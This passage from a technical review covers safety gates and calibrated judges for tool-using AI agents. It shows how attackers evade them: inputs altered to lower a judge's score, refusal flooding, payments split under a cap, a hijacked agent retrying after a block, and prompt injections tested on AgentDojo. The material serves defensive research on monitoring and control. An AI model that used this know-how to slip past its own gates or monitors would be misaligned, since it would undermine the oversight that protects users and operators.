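| Fields swapped after a format change | 0 | 13–18% |
| Cache returns another record's data | 0 | 0–1% |

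These figures describe the faults before validation. For the faults the budget is meant to cover, the researchers measured the drift again after integrity and freshness checks. The 95th percentile was between 0.079 and 0.095, which they rounded up to ε = 0.10. Every fault that changed a label changed exactly one, so they set d = 1. Swapped fields and mixed-up records are far outside this budget, and validation has to catch them before the record reaches the gate.

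The procedure gives a company a way to choose two numbers that it would otherwise have to guess, but those numbers depend on which faults the engineers think to inject. A 95th percentile also leaves out up to 5% of the measured drifts, which may be acceptable for accidents but not for an attacker who can trigger faults.

The budget also assumes that faults occur one at a time. When the researchers combined two label faults, two labels changed, and three faults could change three. One especially harmful combination, a stale cache and a wrong source label, turned 13.6% of the joint-gap witnesses in the finance data into records on which the policy forbids the action.

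The researchers repeated the exercise with a real connection to Marble to see whether a budget carries over to new data. They set ε to 0.052 on one half of the data and tested it on the other. Wrong source labels never led to a changed decision outside the budget. Stale caches did so in 2.0% of cases, swapped fields in 10.3%, and mixed-up cache records in 31%. The calibration held for the faults it was designed for, and almost all the remaining risk came from the faults left to validation.

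### How quickly a record goes stale

The drift from a stale cache depends on how old the cached value is, so a numerical budget needs a matching freshness limit, the maximum age at which the gate still accepts a record. Delattre and colleagues estimated the drift by comparing transactions on the same card at different times. After about 10 seconds, more than 5% of records had drifted beyond the budget of 0.10.

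They then relaxed the freshness limit and counted false allows across the whole system, including those caused by drift beyond the budget.

| Maximum age of the record | 95th percentile of drift | System false allows |
|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 0.174 | 1.8% |
| 30 minutes | 0.239 | 3.4% |
| 6 hours | 0.292 | 5.8% |
| 120 days | 0.306 | 7.1% |

The certificate's only false allows at these ages came from records that had drifted beyond its budget.

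The 10-second figure is less certain than it looks because few cards had two transactions that close together. A finer analysis of ages between 30 and 90 seconds found system false allows of 3–5%, above the 1.8% in the table. The dataset also only approximates how a cached score ages, because it contains separate purchases rather than repeated readings of one risk score. Delattre and colleagues found no limit under a minute that both had enough data and kept system false allows below 1%. They recommend recalculating the score just before each decision.

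The pairs of tool calls that Lilienthal and Hong timed fit well within the ten-second limit, but a task may involve many calls and so take longer. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) reports that agents operating a web browser can take several seconds or longer between reading a page and acting on it. If the gate escalates to a person, the record will almost certainly be too old by the time the person answers, so the system should read it again before acting.

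An alternative is to check the policy's conditions at the moment of the write, when the action takes effect. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) compares several such checks in a PostgreSQL database. In one example, an agent has read that a data snapshot passed validation and is about to publish it. The record's version number changes if someone adds an audit note in the meantime, and also if the snapshot fails a new validation, but only the failed validation makes publishing unsafe.

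A check on the version number blocks the agent in both cases, while a check on the condition blocks it only in the second. In tests, the version check blocked 80% of 1,600 actions that were still safe after a change. A stricter check, which blocks if anything in the system has changed, blocked all of them, and the condition check blocked none. None of the three checks allowed an unsafe write in 3,520 scripted decisions, whereas 45.5% of writes were unsafe without a check. The researchers timed the changes to fall between the read and the write, so the 45.5% is not an estimate for normal operation.

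Checking the written conditions can miss hazards that they don't mention. Zheng and colleagues added five such hazards, such as another job starting to rely on a file that the agent was about to delete, and all five got past the check. The software also has to supply the version number. When the language model supplied it, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes, because some models often gave the wrong number.

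This approach can replace a freshness limit when the database holds the true state. It cannot correct a wrong source label stored in the database, because a second reading returns the same label. A certificate over a neighbourhood can cover that error, so a company may want both.

### Just outside the budget

Delattre and colleagues tested what happens when errors are larger than expected. They kept an exact certificate for d = 1 and ε = 0.10 but let an adversary go beyond what it covered. The table shows the share of approved actions that the adversary could turn into violations.

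| What the adversary can change | Finance | Reliability engineering |
|---|---|---|
| One label and a drift of 0.10 | 0% | 0% |
| One label and a drift of 0.11 | 4.6% | 8.3% |
| One label and a drift of 0.50 | 98% | 99.8% |
| Two labels and a drift of 0.10 | 12.6% | 29.7% |

The payments example shows why the failures begin at once. The gate approves a credit check with a score of 0.42 because a drift of 0.10 takes it exactly to the sanctions limit of 0.52, but a drift of 0.11 takes it over. The size of the jump in failures depends on how many approved records are that close to the limit.

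Delattre and colleagues describe this deterioration as "graceful and visible". It is visible in an experiment because the researchers know the true record. In operation, the gate receives the same record whether the drift is 0.10 or 0.11, so its output would not reveal the problem. To detect it, a company would have to compare some approved actions with fresh data afterwards. The procedure Delattre and colleagues recommend includes auditing approvals.

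### Driving up refusals

An attacker who cannot get a forbidden action approved may still be able to make the gate useless by flooding it with requests close to a limit, all of which it refuses. In a simulation on card transactions, the gate refused 41% of requests before the attack and 99% when the attacker steered every request towards a limit. It made no false allows at any point. The 41% figure is probably too high for ordinary traffic, because the sample contained extra records near the limits.

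The attack is more serious if refused requests go to people, since it can bury one dangerous request under hundreds of harmless ones. One of the two remedies Delattre and colleagues tried was to limit the number of requests from each source. This kept refusals to 37% and discarded 84% of the attacker's requests, but it works only if the attacker cannot easily create new sources.

The other remedy was to reduce ε to 0.02, which lowered refusals from 99% to 75%. The certificate then no longer covered larger drifts, and the researchers estimated the resulting exposure at 24%. If a gate automatically reduced its budget when refusals rose, an attacker could also weaken the gate by causing refusals.

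What the gate tells the agent after a refusal also affects whether the agent makes another unsafe attempt. In Zheng and colleagues' tests with four small language models, agents did so after 48.2% of blocks when they learned only that the version had changed and received possibly outdated data. The rate fell to 1.6% when they learned which condition had failed and its current value. A certified gate could similarly name the label or limit that prevented approval, but an attacker who saw the message would learn where the limit is.

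### How common the problem is

Delattre and colleagues looked for evidence that deployed agents rely on rules like the one in the payments example by searching public code and tool descriptions for numerical limits that depend on the source of the data. About 1,424 policies for cloud systems contained 39 numerical limits, none of which depended on the source of the data. In collections of decision tables and legislation, 5–12% of the items had a limit that depended on a label, but the label always described the subject of the decision, as in the French housing rule.

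They also examined public registries of tools for agents. Of 622 tools that return typed data, 31 looked like possible cases, but on closer review none had a documented limit that depended on the data's source. Banks rarely publish their fraud rules, so the search may have missed the places where such limits are most likely. Still, it found no deployed agent with the problem that the certificate solves, and Delattre and colleagues say they have not measured how common the problem is.

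Security advisories provide some field evidence for the broader problem of acting on outdated facts. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collected 17 advisories for faults that developers had since fixed in three deployed agent products. In 12 of them, an approval did not cover the action the agent took. In the other five, the approval remained in force after the facts behind it had changed. Advisories show that such failures occur in real products, but not how often.

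There is also little research on agents that act on outdated state. A July 2026 survey of security for coding agents, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, lists only two papers on the problem.

Delattre and colleagues have promised to release their code, but as of early October 2026 no independent group appears to have published a replication or detailed critique of their experiments. Readers can already check the theorems and the exact test by hand, but the figures for the learned gates, the budget and the 10-second limit come from one research group.

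## Calibrated guarantees for a fallible safety judge

Enforcing a rule such as the ban on emailing personal data to unapproved recipients requires a judge, a model that reads the message and scores the proposed action. Ray has his judges return a whole number from 0 (clearly safe) to 100 (clearly a violation), then divides it by 100 to get the score. The gate blocks the action if the score is at least a threshold θ and allows it otherwise.

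The judge can fail in two ways. The miss rate is the share of violations that the gate allows, and the false-block rate is the share of compliant actions that it blocks. Lowering θ reduces the miss rate but increases the false-block rate.

The classifier in Claude Code shows how large this trade-off can be. Its first stage is a fast filter instructed to err towards blocking. In Anthropic's tests, this filter alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of 10,000 real tool calls and missed 6.6% of the dangerous actions from real sessions. A second stage uses step-by-step reasoning to re-examine whatever the filter flags. Adding it reduced wrong blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. Both stages read the same text except for the final instruction.

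### The Neyman–Pearson frontier

For each tolerated miss rate, the Neyman–Pearson frontier gives the lowest false-block rate that any rule can achieve with the same information. Suppose a judge gives only three ratings, distributed as follows.

| Rating | Share of violations | Share of compliant actions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60% | 5% | 12 |
| Medium | 30% | 25% | 1.2 |
| Low | 10% | 70% | 0.14 |

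Blocking only the high ratings misses 40% of violations and wrongly blocks 5% of compliant actions. If the company tolerates only 25% misses, the gate has to catch another 15% of all violations. Blocking medium ratings adds 0.83 percentage points of false blocks for each extra point of violations caught, while blocking low ratings adds 7. The best rule therefore blocks all high ratings and a random half of the medium ones, which wrongly blocks 17.5% of compliant actions. Any other way of catching 75% of violations would replace some of these blocks with blocks of lower-rated actions, which stop more compliant actions for each violation caught.

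The same argument works for any kind of information *u*. The best rule ranks cases by the likelihood ratio

P(u | violation) / P(u | compliant),

blocks those above a cut-off and, if necessary, chooses at random among those exactly on it. A threshold on the judge's score achieves this only if a higher score always means a higher ratio.

A wrapper, such as a second threshold or a formula that rescales the scores, cannot improve on the frontier. The frontier is the minimum over all rules that turn the same information into a decision, and a wrapper is one of those rules.

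If "the same information" means the judge's score, no further processing of the score can help. If it means the text that the judge reads, the frontier describes an ideal reader, and a real judge may fall well short of it. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026) compares models given only the definition of each rule with the same models given examples as well. With one set of examples, Perplexity Decider v1.2 caught 98.5% of violations instead of 86.4%, and its false alarms fell from 1.12% to 0.37%. Twelve other models also improved on both measures. If the examples were the same for every action under a rule, they added no information about the individual case, so the models had not been making the best use of the text.

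More information about the case cannot worsen the frontier, because the best rule can ignore it, but a particular judge may still do worse with it. When Anthropic gave its classifier the agent's own messages and the tool outputs, the classifier performed worse on the dangerous actions from real sessions.

### Setting the threshold from known violations

Nobody knows the true distribution of scores, so a company cannot read θ off the frontier. Conformal calibration sets it from a sample of known violations. Let δ be the miss rate the company will tolerate. The procedure, as Ray applies it to a single decision, is:

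1. Collect *n* violations that played no part in building the judge, and score each one.
2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Compute k = ⌊(n + 1)δ⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down.
4. Set θ to the k-th smallest score. If k = 0, block everything.
5. Allow a new action only if its score is below θ.

With 39 known violations and δ = 0.05, *k* is 2. If the three lowest scores are 0.31, 0.42 and 0.55, then θ is 0.42.

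This works because a new violation's score, when ranked with the other 39, is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 40, provided all 40 cases are exchangeable. The proof in *Brain-Prompt Injection* (2026) relies on this step. The gate allows the new violation only if its score is among the two lowest, which has probability 2/40, or 5%. In general, the probability is at most k/(n + 1), which never exceeds δ. Ties can only lower it, because the gate blocks a score equal to θ. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) states the same rule as a lemma for other learned filters that refuse unsafe actions.

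The rank *k* must be at least 1, so (n + 1)δ must be at least 1. For δ = 0.05, this requires at least 19 known violations. With 18, (n + 1)δ is 0.95, which rounds down to *k* = 0, and the gate blocks everything however good the judge is. With 19, θ is the lowest score among the known violations, so a single violation that the judge fails to recognise can make the threshold very strict.

The proof does not require the score to be a true probability. *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026), which applies a similar method to choosing between models, reports violation rates well below a 10% target even though the underlying probabilities were badly calibrated.

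A weaker judge has to block more compliant actions to meet the same target. Ray calibrated several judges to δ = 0.10 on 60 labelled tool calls. A model with 0.5 billion parameters, barely better than chance, met the target only by blocking every compliant action. A model with 3 billion parameters blocked 58% of them, with an average miss rate of 6.9%, and one with 7 billion blocked 3%, with an average miss rate of 6.4%.

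The developer also has to finish designing the judge before calibrating it. *SafeCommit* (2026) requires the developer to fix the prompt's wording and the score's weights before using the calibration cases. A developer who tries ten prompts on the known violations and keeps the one that scores them highest has fitted the judge to those cases, and new violations will probably score lower.

### An average, not a promise for each input

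The 5% is an average over both which violation arrives next and which violations happened to be in the calibration sample. A company calibrates once and keeps the resulting threshold, whose miss rate may be above or below δ.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the miss rate of a calibrated gate follows a beta distribution if the cases are independent and no scores tie. With 19 violations and δ = 0.05, the mean miss rate is exactly 5%, but the chance of exceeding 5% is 0.95¹⁹, or about 38%, and the chance of exceeding 10% is about 14%. With 1,999 violations, the miss rate usually lies between 4% and 6%.

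Conformal calibration limits the error rate on average, but a company can also ask for a threshold whose own error rate stays below the target with a stated confidence. Tong, Feng and Li (2016) give a method for choosing one in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)*. They also simulated the common shortcut of picking the threshold that gives at most 5% errors on the sample. Across 1,000 simulated datasets, only about half of the resulting classifiers had a true error rate below 5%. Their stricter method needs about three times as many known violations as conformal calibration does.

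| Tolerated miss rate | Fewest violations for the average guarantee | Fewest violations for 95% confidence in the chosen threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

Under either guarantee, a rare kind of violation, such as personal data in scanned documents, may still get through every time.

Exchangeability has to hold only for the violations. If employees start writing different harmless emails, the bound on misses stays valid, though the false-block rate may change. The bound may fail if the violations change. Ray tested Llama Guard 3, a content filter, at its built-in setting. It missed 15% of the violations in his 60 tool calls and 46% of the attacker goals from AgentDojo, with false-block rates of about 10% on both. A threshold calibrated on one kind of violation may therefore be far too lenient for another.

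*Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) examines whether a calibrated guarantee carries over to deployment in a system that flags unsupported citations. With a target of catching 90% of errors, the system caught 90% on held-out cases from the calibration source. Whether the guarantee held in deployment depended on how difficult the errors were in each setting. Recalibrating on errors from deployment restored the guarantee, but people then had to review more citations.

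### Ray's test of 23 judges

Ray scored 132 items from AgentDojo with 23 judges, including commercial models and dedicated safety filters. The 97 user tasks counted as compliant and the 35 attacker goals as violations. He then split the items into two balanced halves 500 times, each time calibrating on one half and testing on the other.

At δ = 0.05, the procedure blocked everything for every judge. It would have done the same for a perfect judge, because half of the 35 violations is 17 or 18, fewer than the required 19.

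At δ = 0.10, the results depend on the judge. Gemma-2-9B, a mid-sized open model that Ray used as his reference, missed 1.0% of violations but wrongly blocked 78% of compliant tasks (95% interval 66–90%). At δ = 0.20, it missed 13.8% of violations, but the upper confidence limit was 26.4%, so the data are not enough to confirm that it met the target.

Gemma's miss rate at δ = 0.10 is much lower than the calibration required. With 17 or 18 calibration violations, *k* is 1, and if all scores were different, the average miss rate would be about 5–6%. Ties probably explain the difference, since language models often return only a few distinct scores, and when many actions share the threshold score, the gate has to block all of them. *ConformalGuard* (2026) studies how such coarse scores affect calibration, though it calibrates on legitimate cases to limit false alarms instead of misses.

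More violations would remove the forced blocking at δ = 0.05, but they might not make the gate usable. Ray also tested eight judges on AgentHarm, a benchmark with 176 harmful and 176 harmless tasks. At δ = 0.10, the judges still blocked 32–84% of the harmless tasks.

The AgentDojo items were also a difficult test because they were bare instructions, without the earlier conversation or any indication of who had given them. Some of the attacker goals look harmless on their own and count as violations only because an attacker planted them, so part of the 78% may reflect missing information. This experiment does not measure whether a gate that read the full context would do better or worse.

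The area under the curve (AUC), a common measure of a judge's quality, is of limited help in choosing a judge. AUC is the probability that a random violation scores higher than a random compliant action. It ranged from 0.66 to 0.86 in this study, but three judges with an AUC of about 0.81 had visibly different error rates when few false blocks were tolerable. Ray recommends stating the required error rates directly, for instance at most 5% misses with at most 10% false blocks.

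### An adversary who alters what the judge reads

An attacker can break exchangeability by changing the text around an action so that the judge gives it a lower score.

Ray's adversary knows the judge and the threshold and may change the judge's input by up to a budget ρ, such as a maximum number of inserted words. These changes do not affect the proposed action, its effects or the correct answer. A neighbourhood certificate, by contrast, covers changes that may alter the correct answer.

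Let r(θ) be the miss rate at threshold θ without an attack. Let η be the largest increase in the miss rate that the adversary can cause at any threshold. The definition covers every threshold because nobody knows in advance which one calibration will choose. The bound then takes two steps:

- At the calibrated threshold θ̂, the miss rate under attack is at most r(θ̂) + η.
- Averaged over calibration samples, r(θ̂) is at most δ, so the average miss rate under attack is at most δ + η.

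With δ = 0.05 and η = 0.03, up to 8% of violations could get through on average. This limit applies to one decision, so the allowance has to be divided among the actions in a task with several.

The conformal bound also loosens without an attacker when calibration and deployment cases come from different distributions. *CRC-Screen* (2026), on screening DNA orders for hazards, cites a theorem that adds a correction to the bound for this mismatch.

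If η is known and smaller than δ, the company can restore the original guarantee by calibrating to δ − η. The average miss rate is then at most δ − η without an attack and at most δ with one. For δ = 0.10 and η = 0.04, the new target is 0.06, which requires 16 known violations instead of 9. For η = 0.09, the target is 0.01, which requires 99. If η is at least δ, no positive target remains and this method can only block everything.

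Meeting the stricter target also means blocking more compliant actions. In one of Ray's simulations, the judge's scores for violations and compliant actions follow two bell curves whose centres are 2.5 standard deviations apart. With this judge, a gate that misses 10% of violations must block at least 11% of compliant actions. That minimum rises to 17% if the gate misses 6% of violations, and to 43% if it misses 1%.

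In Ray's experiment with altered inputs, the miss rate rose by 0.20–0.60 for 8 of 11 judges. These increases cannot serve as η in the formula, because η is the worst case over every permitted alteration and every threshold, and the experiment tried only one alteration at one threshold. Another alteration might cause more misses, including for the three judges whose miss rates did not clearly rise. Testing more alterations can raise the estimate of η but cannot show that the worst alteration has been found.

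A measured increase in misses can still rule out calibrating to the tightened target, δ − η. If an alteration within the budget truly raises a judge's misses by 0.20, then η is at least 0.20, and for δ = 0.10 the target is negative, which no gate can meet. But the sample contained only 35 violations, and the confidence interval for the smallest of the eight increases started at about 0.03. The gate might also miss fewer violations at a lower threshold. Ray concludes that the experiment can neither certify nor refute calibration with a margin.

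Alternatively, the calibration can account for the attack. For each known violation, it uses the lowest score the adversary could produce within the budget, and θ is the k-th smallest of these worst-case scores. An attacked violation can pass only if its worst-case score is below θ, so by the same ranking argument, the average miss rate is at most δ. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) describes the general form of this method, which replaces each calibration case's loss with its worst case over a set of perturbations.

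But finding the worst-case score is "itself a certification problem", as *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) points out. The methods used for neighbourhood certificates can help:

- If a proof shows that no permitted alteration can lower a score by more than *M*, the gate can calibrate normally and then lower θ by *M*. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) uses a shift of this kind for control systems.
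- If the judge's score is stable under random noise, smoothing can bound the effect of an alteration. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) combines smoothing certificates with conformal risk control.

Both need a precise definition of the permitted alterations, which is easier to write for numbers than for language. Ray lists as an open problem how to verify η against rewordings using a finite sample. A company can reduce this risk by writing as many of its rules as possible in code and using the judge only for questions that require reading.

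## From one approved action to a whole task

A calibrated judge limits the chance of missing one violation, but an agent may take dozens of actions in a task. Suppose a hijacked agent proposes 20 violations in a row, and the judge misses each with probability 1%, independently of the others. The gate stops all 20 with probability 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, which leaves an 18% chance that at least one takes effect. For a miss rate β and H violating steps, Ray gives the general formula

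1 − (1 − β)^H.

Most tasks contain far fewer violations. If each step is a violation with probability *q*, the risk per step is *q*β instead of β. With *q* at 5%, the risk over 20 steps falls to about 1%. However, an attacker who can make the agent keep trying pushes *q* towards one.

The 18% figure also assumes that the misses are independent. If the judge misses violations because it always misreads a certain phrase, it may miss all 20 or none, and the chance of at least one miss stays at 1%. Without any assumption about how the misses are related, the chance can be anywhere from 1% to 20%.

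### Dividing the error allowance

The upper figure is the union bound. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. Ray therefore calibrates the judge to miss at most δ/H of the violations at each step, which keeps the chance of an unsafe episode (one run of a task) at or below δ. The threshold is the k-th smallest score among n known violations, with k = ⌊(n + 1)δ/H⌋. For δ = 0.05, k reaches 1 only with at least 19 known violations for a single decision, 199 for a task of 10 steps, and 1,999 for a task of 100 steps.

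The gate also blocks more of the compliant actions when it has to miss fewer violations. The simulated judge from the previous section has to block about 20% of compliant actions to miss only 5% of violations, and about 53% to miss only 0.5%.

The union bound is valid however the errors are related, but it is too strict when they tend to occur together. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) argues that errors normally do occur together in pipelines built on language models, because the steps share inputs and internal representations. In Ray's own simulation of 20-step episodes, however, the bound was only slightly too strict, with a violation getting through in 4.9% of episodes against a target of 5%.

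Calibrating on whole episodes avoids the division by H. Each recorded episode's value is the lowest score the judge gave to any violation in it. An episode without violations cannot produce a miss, so its value is infinite. The threshold is the k-th smallest of these n values, with k = ⌊(n + 1)δ⌋. A new episode contains a miss only if its lowest violation score falls below the threshold, and by the usual ranking argument this happens with average probability at most δ. Nineteen episodes are enough for δ = 0.05, whatever their length. The method requires a label for every violation in the calibration episodes, and complete episodes must be exchangeable with those in deployment.

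Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, also calibrate on complete runs. They combine the risk scores of the steps, S₁ to S_T, into

1 − (1 − S₁)(1 − S₂)…(1 − S_T),

and accept a run if the result is below a calibrated limit. Ten steps with a modest score of 0.1 each give 0.65, so many small risks can lead to a refusal. The steps of a run may depend on each other in any way. But the main rule judges a finished run, by which time an irreversible payment at the third step has already gone out. Opoku and Banahene add an alarm that can stop a run partway. For a gate on individual actions, Ray's version is the better fit, because it sets a threshold that the gate can apply before each action.

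### Certificates that depend on sampling

Randomised smoothing has the same problem over the life of a deployment, because its error allowance α applies to each decision separately. At the usual α of 0.001, the union bound on the chance of at least one wrong certificate reaches 100% after 1,000 decisions. A company that wants at most a 1% chance of ever issuing a wrong certificate over T decisions has to reduce α to 0.01/T.

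A smaller α lowers the confidence bound on the pass rate, so the gate can allow fewer failures in the same number of samples. With 2,000 noisy copies in each of eight branches and a threshold of 0.90, the gate can normally certify an action even if six copies fail in a branch. If the 1% chance of error has to cover a million decisions, a single failure in a branch prevents certification.

This explains the collapse that Delattre and colleagues measured in their finance test, where the smoothing gate ended up approving 0.5% of the safe actions. In reliability engineering and operations, the share reached zero sooner, and they call the corrected gate vacuous. They also tried two remedies:

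- Giving early decisions a larger part of the allowance let the gate approve 21% of safe actions at first and almost none later.
- Drawing up to 8,000 copies when a case was unclear raised the share to 22–29%, at 4 to 16 times the sampling cost.

Both stayed well below the share that the Lipschitz gate approved. The deterministic tests (Lipschitz, exact and complete verification) have no allowance to divide across decisions, so their certificates do not weaken as the number of decisions grows. If a trained network has learned a limit wrongly, however, it still produces another false allow whenever a matching record arrives.

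### Permitted actions with a forbidden result

A gate that checks every action correctly can still let a harmful sequence through. If the policy permits payments of up to 500, an agent can send one recipient 4,500 in ten payments of 450, and a gate that checks each payment separately will approve all ten.

A stateful rule, which remembers earlier actions, solves this. A counter is enough to enforce Ray's daily cap per recipient. With a cap of 1,000, the first two payments of 450 to the same recipient go through and the third does not.

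The designer must also decide when to update the counter, because a transfer can fail or time out after the gate approves it. *Agenra* (2026), a rule language with a formally verified core, counts every approved attempt against the quota, even if its outcome is unknown, and never subtracts it later, so the recorded total can be too high but not too low. Its proofs assume one call at a time. If a system checked two payments in parallel against the same total, both could pass even if together they exceeded the cap. An agent could also split the money among several recipients, and only a second counter for the overall total would catch this.

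Data leaks are harder, because there is no amount to add up. In *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe a user who asks an agent to set up a new project with a configuration file copied from another project, then publish the new project on GitHub. The first tool call copies a file that contains a private access key, and the second makes the key public. They observed that this can happen with Claude 4.5 Haiku, even without an attacker. According to them, a fixed global policy could prevent the leak only through a blanket restriction that users would soon disable, such as cutting off network access.

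To stop only the harmful combination, the gate has to take into account where the published data came from. *ToolGuardian* (2026) describes a case where a database tool and a GitHub tool are each acceptable alone, but the policy denies calling the GitHub tool after the database tool because records would flow to an outside repository. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) goes further, using a monitor that records messages, tool calls and results in a graph of which led to which. A rule can then refer to the whole chain of events that led to a call, for instance by permitting the call only if the chain includes the required approval.

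Some attacks get past stateful rules too. *Sapien* (2026), a policy engine with such rules, assumes that a hijacked agent can make any sequence of calls that the policy permits. In 82.1% of the AgentDojo attacks that still succeeded, telling harmless from malicious behaviour depended on meaning. A fallible judge would have to decide those cases, and its misses accumulate over a task as before.

### How a block changes the next proposal

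The calculations so far treat the agent's proposals as fixed, but an agent usually tries something else after an action is refused. The violations it proposes after a block may differ from those in the calibration sample, in which case the calibrated miss rate no longer applies to them. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) also warns that good calibration at each step does not guarantee good calibration over a run, because earlier decisions alter later states.

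Ray constructs a two-step example that shows how large the effect can be:

- The first proposal gets a high score 40% of the time, and is then a violation with probability 80%. Otherwise it gets a low score, and is a violation with probability 20%.
- If the gate allows the proposal, the episode ends.
- If the gate blocks it, the agent makes a second proposal, which always gets a low score. This is a violation with probability 60% if the first score was high, but only 2% if the first score was low.

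Suppose a gate blocks high scores and allows low ones. It lets a violation through on the first proposal in 0.6 × 0.2 = 12% of episodes. But after each block the agent tries again, and the gate allows the low-scoring retry. Violations on these retries add 0.4 × 0.6 = 24 percentage points, so the true risk is 36%.

To do better, the gate has to use a record of what it blocked. The best policy for a risk of 5% blocks 0.551 compliant proposals per episode on average. It always blocks a high-scoring first proposal and the retry that follows. It blocks a low-scoring first proposal at random in about 65% of episodes, then allows the retry. A gate that uses only the current score and the step number has to block 0.863 compliant proposals per episode, and one with a single fixed threshold, 1.137.

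The closed-loop frontier gives the lowest such cost for each level of risk, taking the agent's reactions into account. Ray could calculate it here because he specified those reactions. He proves that logs recorded before a company installs a gate are not enough to estimate the frontier for a real agent.

The proof compares two agents, A and B. Without a gate, they behave identically, sometimes proposing a violation first but never second. After a block, A makes a compliant proposal, while B sometimes proposes another violation. The judge gives every proposal the same score, so a gate that tolerates no risk must block the first proposal of both agents. It can then let A continue, but it must block B again. The two agents therefore need different amounts of blocking, but no analysis of logs recorded without a gate can tell which agent the company has, because those logs don't show how an agent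 responds to a block.

Calibrating on whole episodes has the same problem. Episodes recorded without a gate are not exchangeable with episodes in which a gate intervenes, and changing the gate's threshold changes the episodes again.

In *Influence Is Not Authority*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) observed such reactions in live runs of 14 tasks with AttriGuard, a defence against prompt injection. When outside text conflicted with the user's request, AttriGuard cut the tracked unauthorised outcome from 24.3% of runs to 2.9%. But after a block, the agent sometimes did what the user had asked and sometimes failed to. In the version tested, an intervention could also change whether a later sensitive call received the ordinary security check.

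### Ray's reruns with a gate in place

Ray also tested gates inside the agent loop. A language model with 7 billion parameters worked through AgentDojo's four groups of tasks while exposed to a prompt injection meant to divert it. He ran 949 episodes without a gate and 949 with each of two judges, which scored every tool call before it ran.

| Gate | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
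|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 (4.7%) | 25.4% |
| 7-billion-parameter judge, threshold 0.7 | 12% | 30 (3.2%) | 24.3% |
| 3-billion-parameter judge, threshold 0.5 | 78% | 4 (0.4%) | 18.0% |

The stricter gate clearly reduced successful attacks, but it did so by blocking most of what the agent tried to do. The lighter gate's effect on attacks was not statistically significant. The overall attack success rates look low because 560 of the 949 episodes were office tasks, in which no attack succeeded even without a gate. In the other 389 episodes, attacks succeeded 11.6% of the time without a gate and 1.0% with the stricter one. On the office tasks, the stricter gate blocked 85% of calls and lowered task completion from 26.4% to 16.3%.

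Good results on isolated instructions did not carry over to whole tasks. Gemma-2-9B, the reference judge in Ray's static tests, did not significantly reduce successful attacks at any of the three thresholds he tried. On banking tasks, the strictest threshold blocked 35% of calls, but successful attacks fell only from 12 to 9 out of 144.

To look for attacks that a gate might cause, Ray reran the 389 episodes and compared each one with and without a gate. The strict gate prevented 34 attacks that had succeeded without it, but 5 attacks succeeded only with the gate. The lighter gate prevented 29 attacks, but 22 succeeded only with it. According to Ray, a block can steer the agent onto a path where the attack works, and he treats these cases as proof of feedback.

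Some of the 22 attacks may be due to chance. The ungated agent fell for 45 attacks in the first run and 38 in the second, although its settings were meant to suppress randomness, so two ungated runs of the same tasks would also disagree on some episodes. Ray does not report how many, so it is unclear how many of the 22 attacks the lighter gate caused.

### A risk limit that holds for any agent

If nobody can predict how an agent will react to a blocked action, a designer can plan for the worst reaction. Baheri and Wei (2026) do this in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*, using a filter that limits the probability of irreversible harm over a whole task. The limit applies to every agent that acts through the filter, including a hijacked one.

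Engineers first choose a few true-or-false facts, such as "the agent can write files", "the agent is in a protected directory" and "an irreversible call has run". The values of these facts make up the state. The actions are types of tool call, plus HALT, which ends the episode safely and hands over to a person. The method assumes that the next state depends only on the current state and action, which makes the system a finite Markov model.

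The probabilities in this model come from logs. For each pair of state and action, the engineers list the states that could follow, and the software counts how often each one did. Because the counts are only estimates, the method keeps every set of probabilities whose total difference from the observed frequencies is at most

r = √( (2/n) · ln( (2^m − 2) · R / α ) ).

Here *n* is the number of observations for the pair, *m* the number of possible next states, *R* the number of pairs with more than one possible outcome, and α the accepted chance that any of these uncertainty sets excludes the true probabilities. With two possible outcomes, 100 pairs and α = 0.05, 1,000 observations give r = 0.129. The probability of the worse outcome can be up to half of r higher than observed. So even if a call never caused harm in 1,000 tries, the method allows for a 6.4% chance that it will. With 10,000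 observations, that falls to 2.0%.

An agent's logs are not a random sample, because earlier results influence which situations come up again. The engineers therefore fix *n* before they look at the logs, and the software uses exactly the first *n* observations of each pair. If a pair has fewer than *n* observations, the uncertainty set contains every possible distribution over the listed outcomes. The calculation then uses the worst of these distributions, so the filter blocks a rarely observed action if it could lead to harm.

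The final calculation works backwards from the end of the task. Let V_j(s) be the highest probability of harm from state *s* with *j* calls left. It is 1 if harm has already occurred, and 0 if no calls are left and no harm has occurred. Otherwise,

V_j(s) = max Σ p(s′) · V_{j−1}(s′),

where the sum runs over the next states s′, and the maximum covers every permitted action and every set of probabilities *p* in the uncertainty set. The software starts with all actions permitted and forbids them one at a time, preferring those that reduce risk the most at the least cost to the task. It stops when the value at the start of the task is below a chosen risk ceiling. A filter that permits only HALT always meets the ceiling, so this guarantee can be vacuous too.

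With confidence 1 − α over the logs, no agent behind the filter can exceed the ceiling. The bound covers the whole task, including any way the agent reacts to a blocked action, so there is no allowance to divide among steps. A company can replace the language model without repeating the calculation, as long as the tools, their environment, the permissions, the chosen facts and the definition of harm stay the same.

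### Tests of the filter

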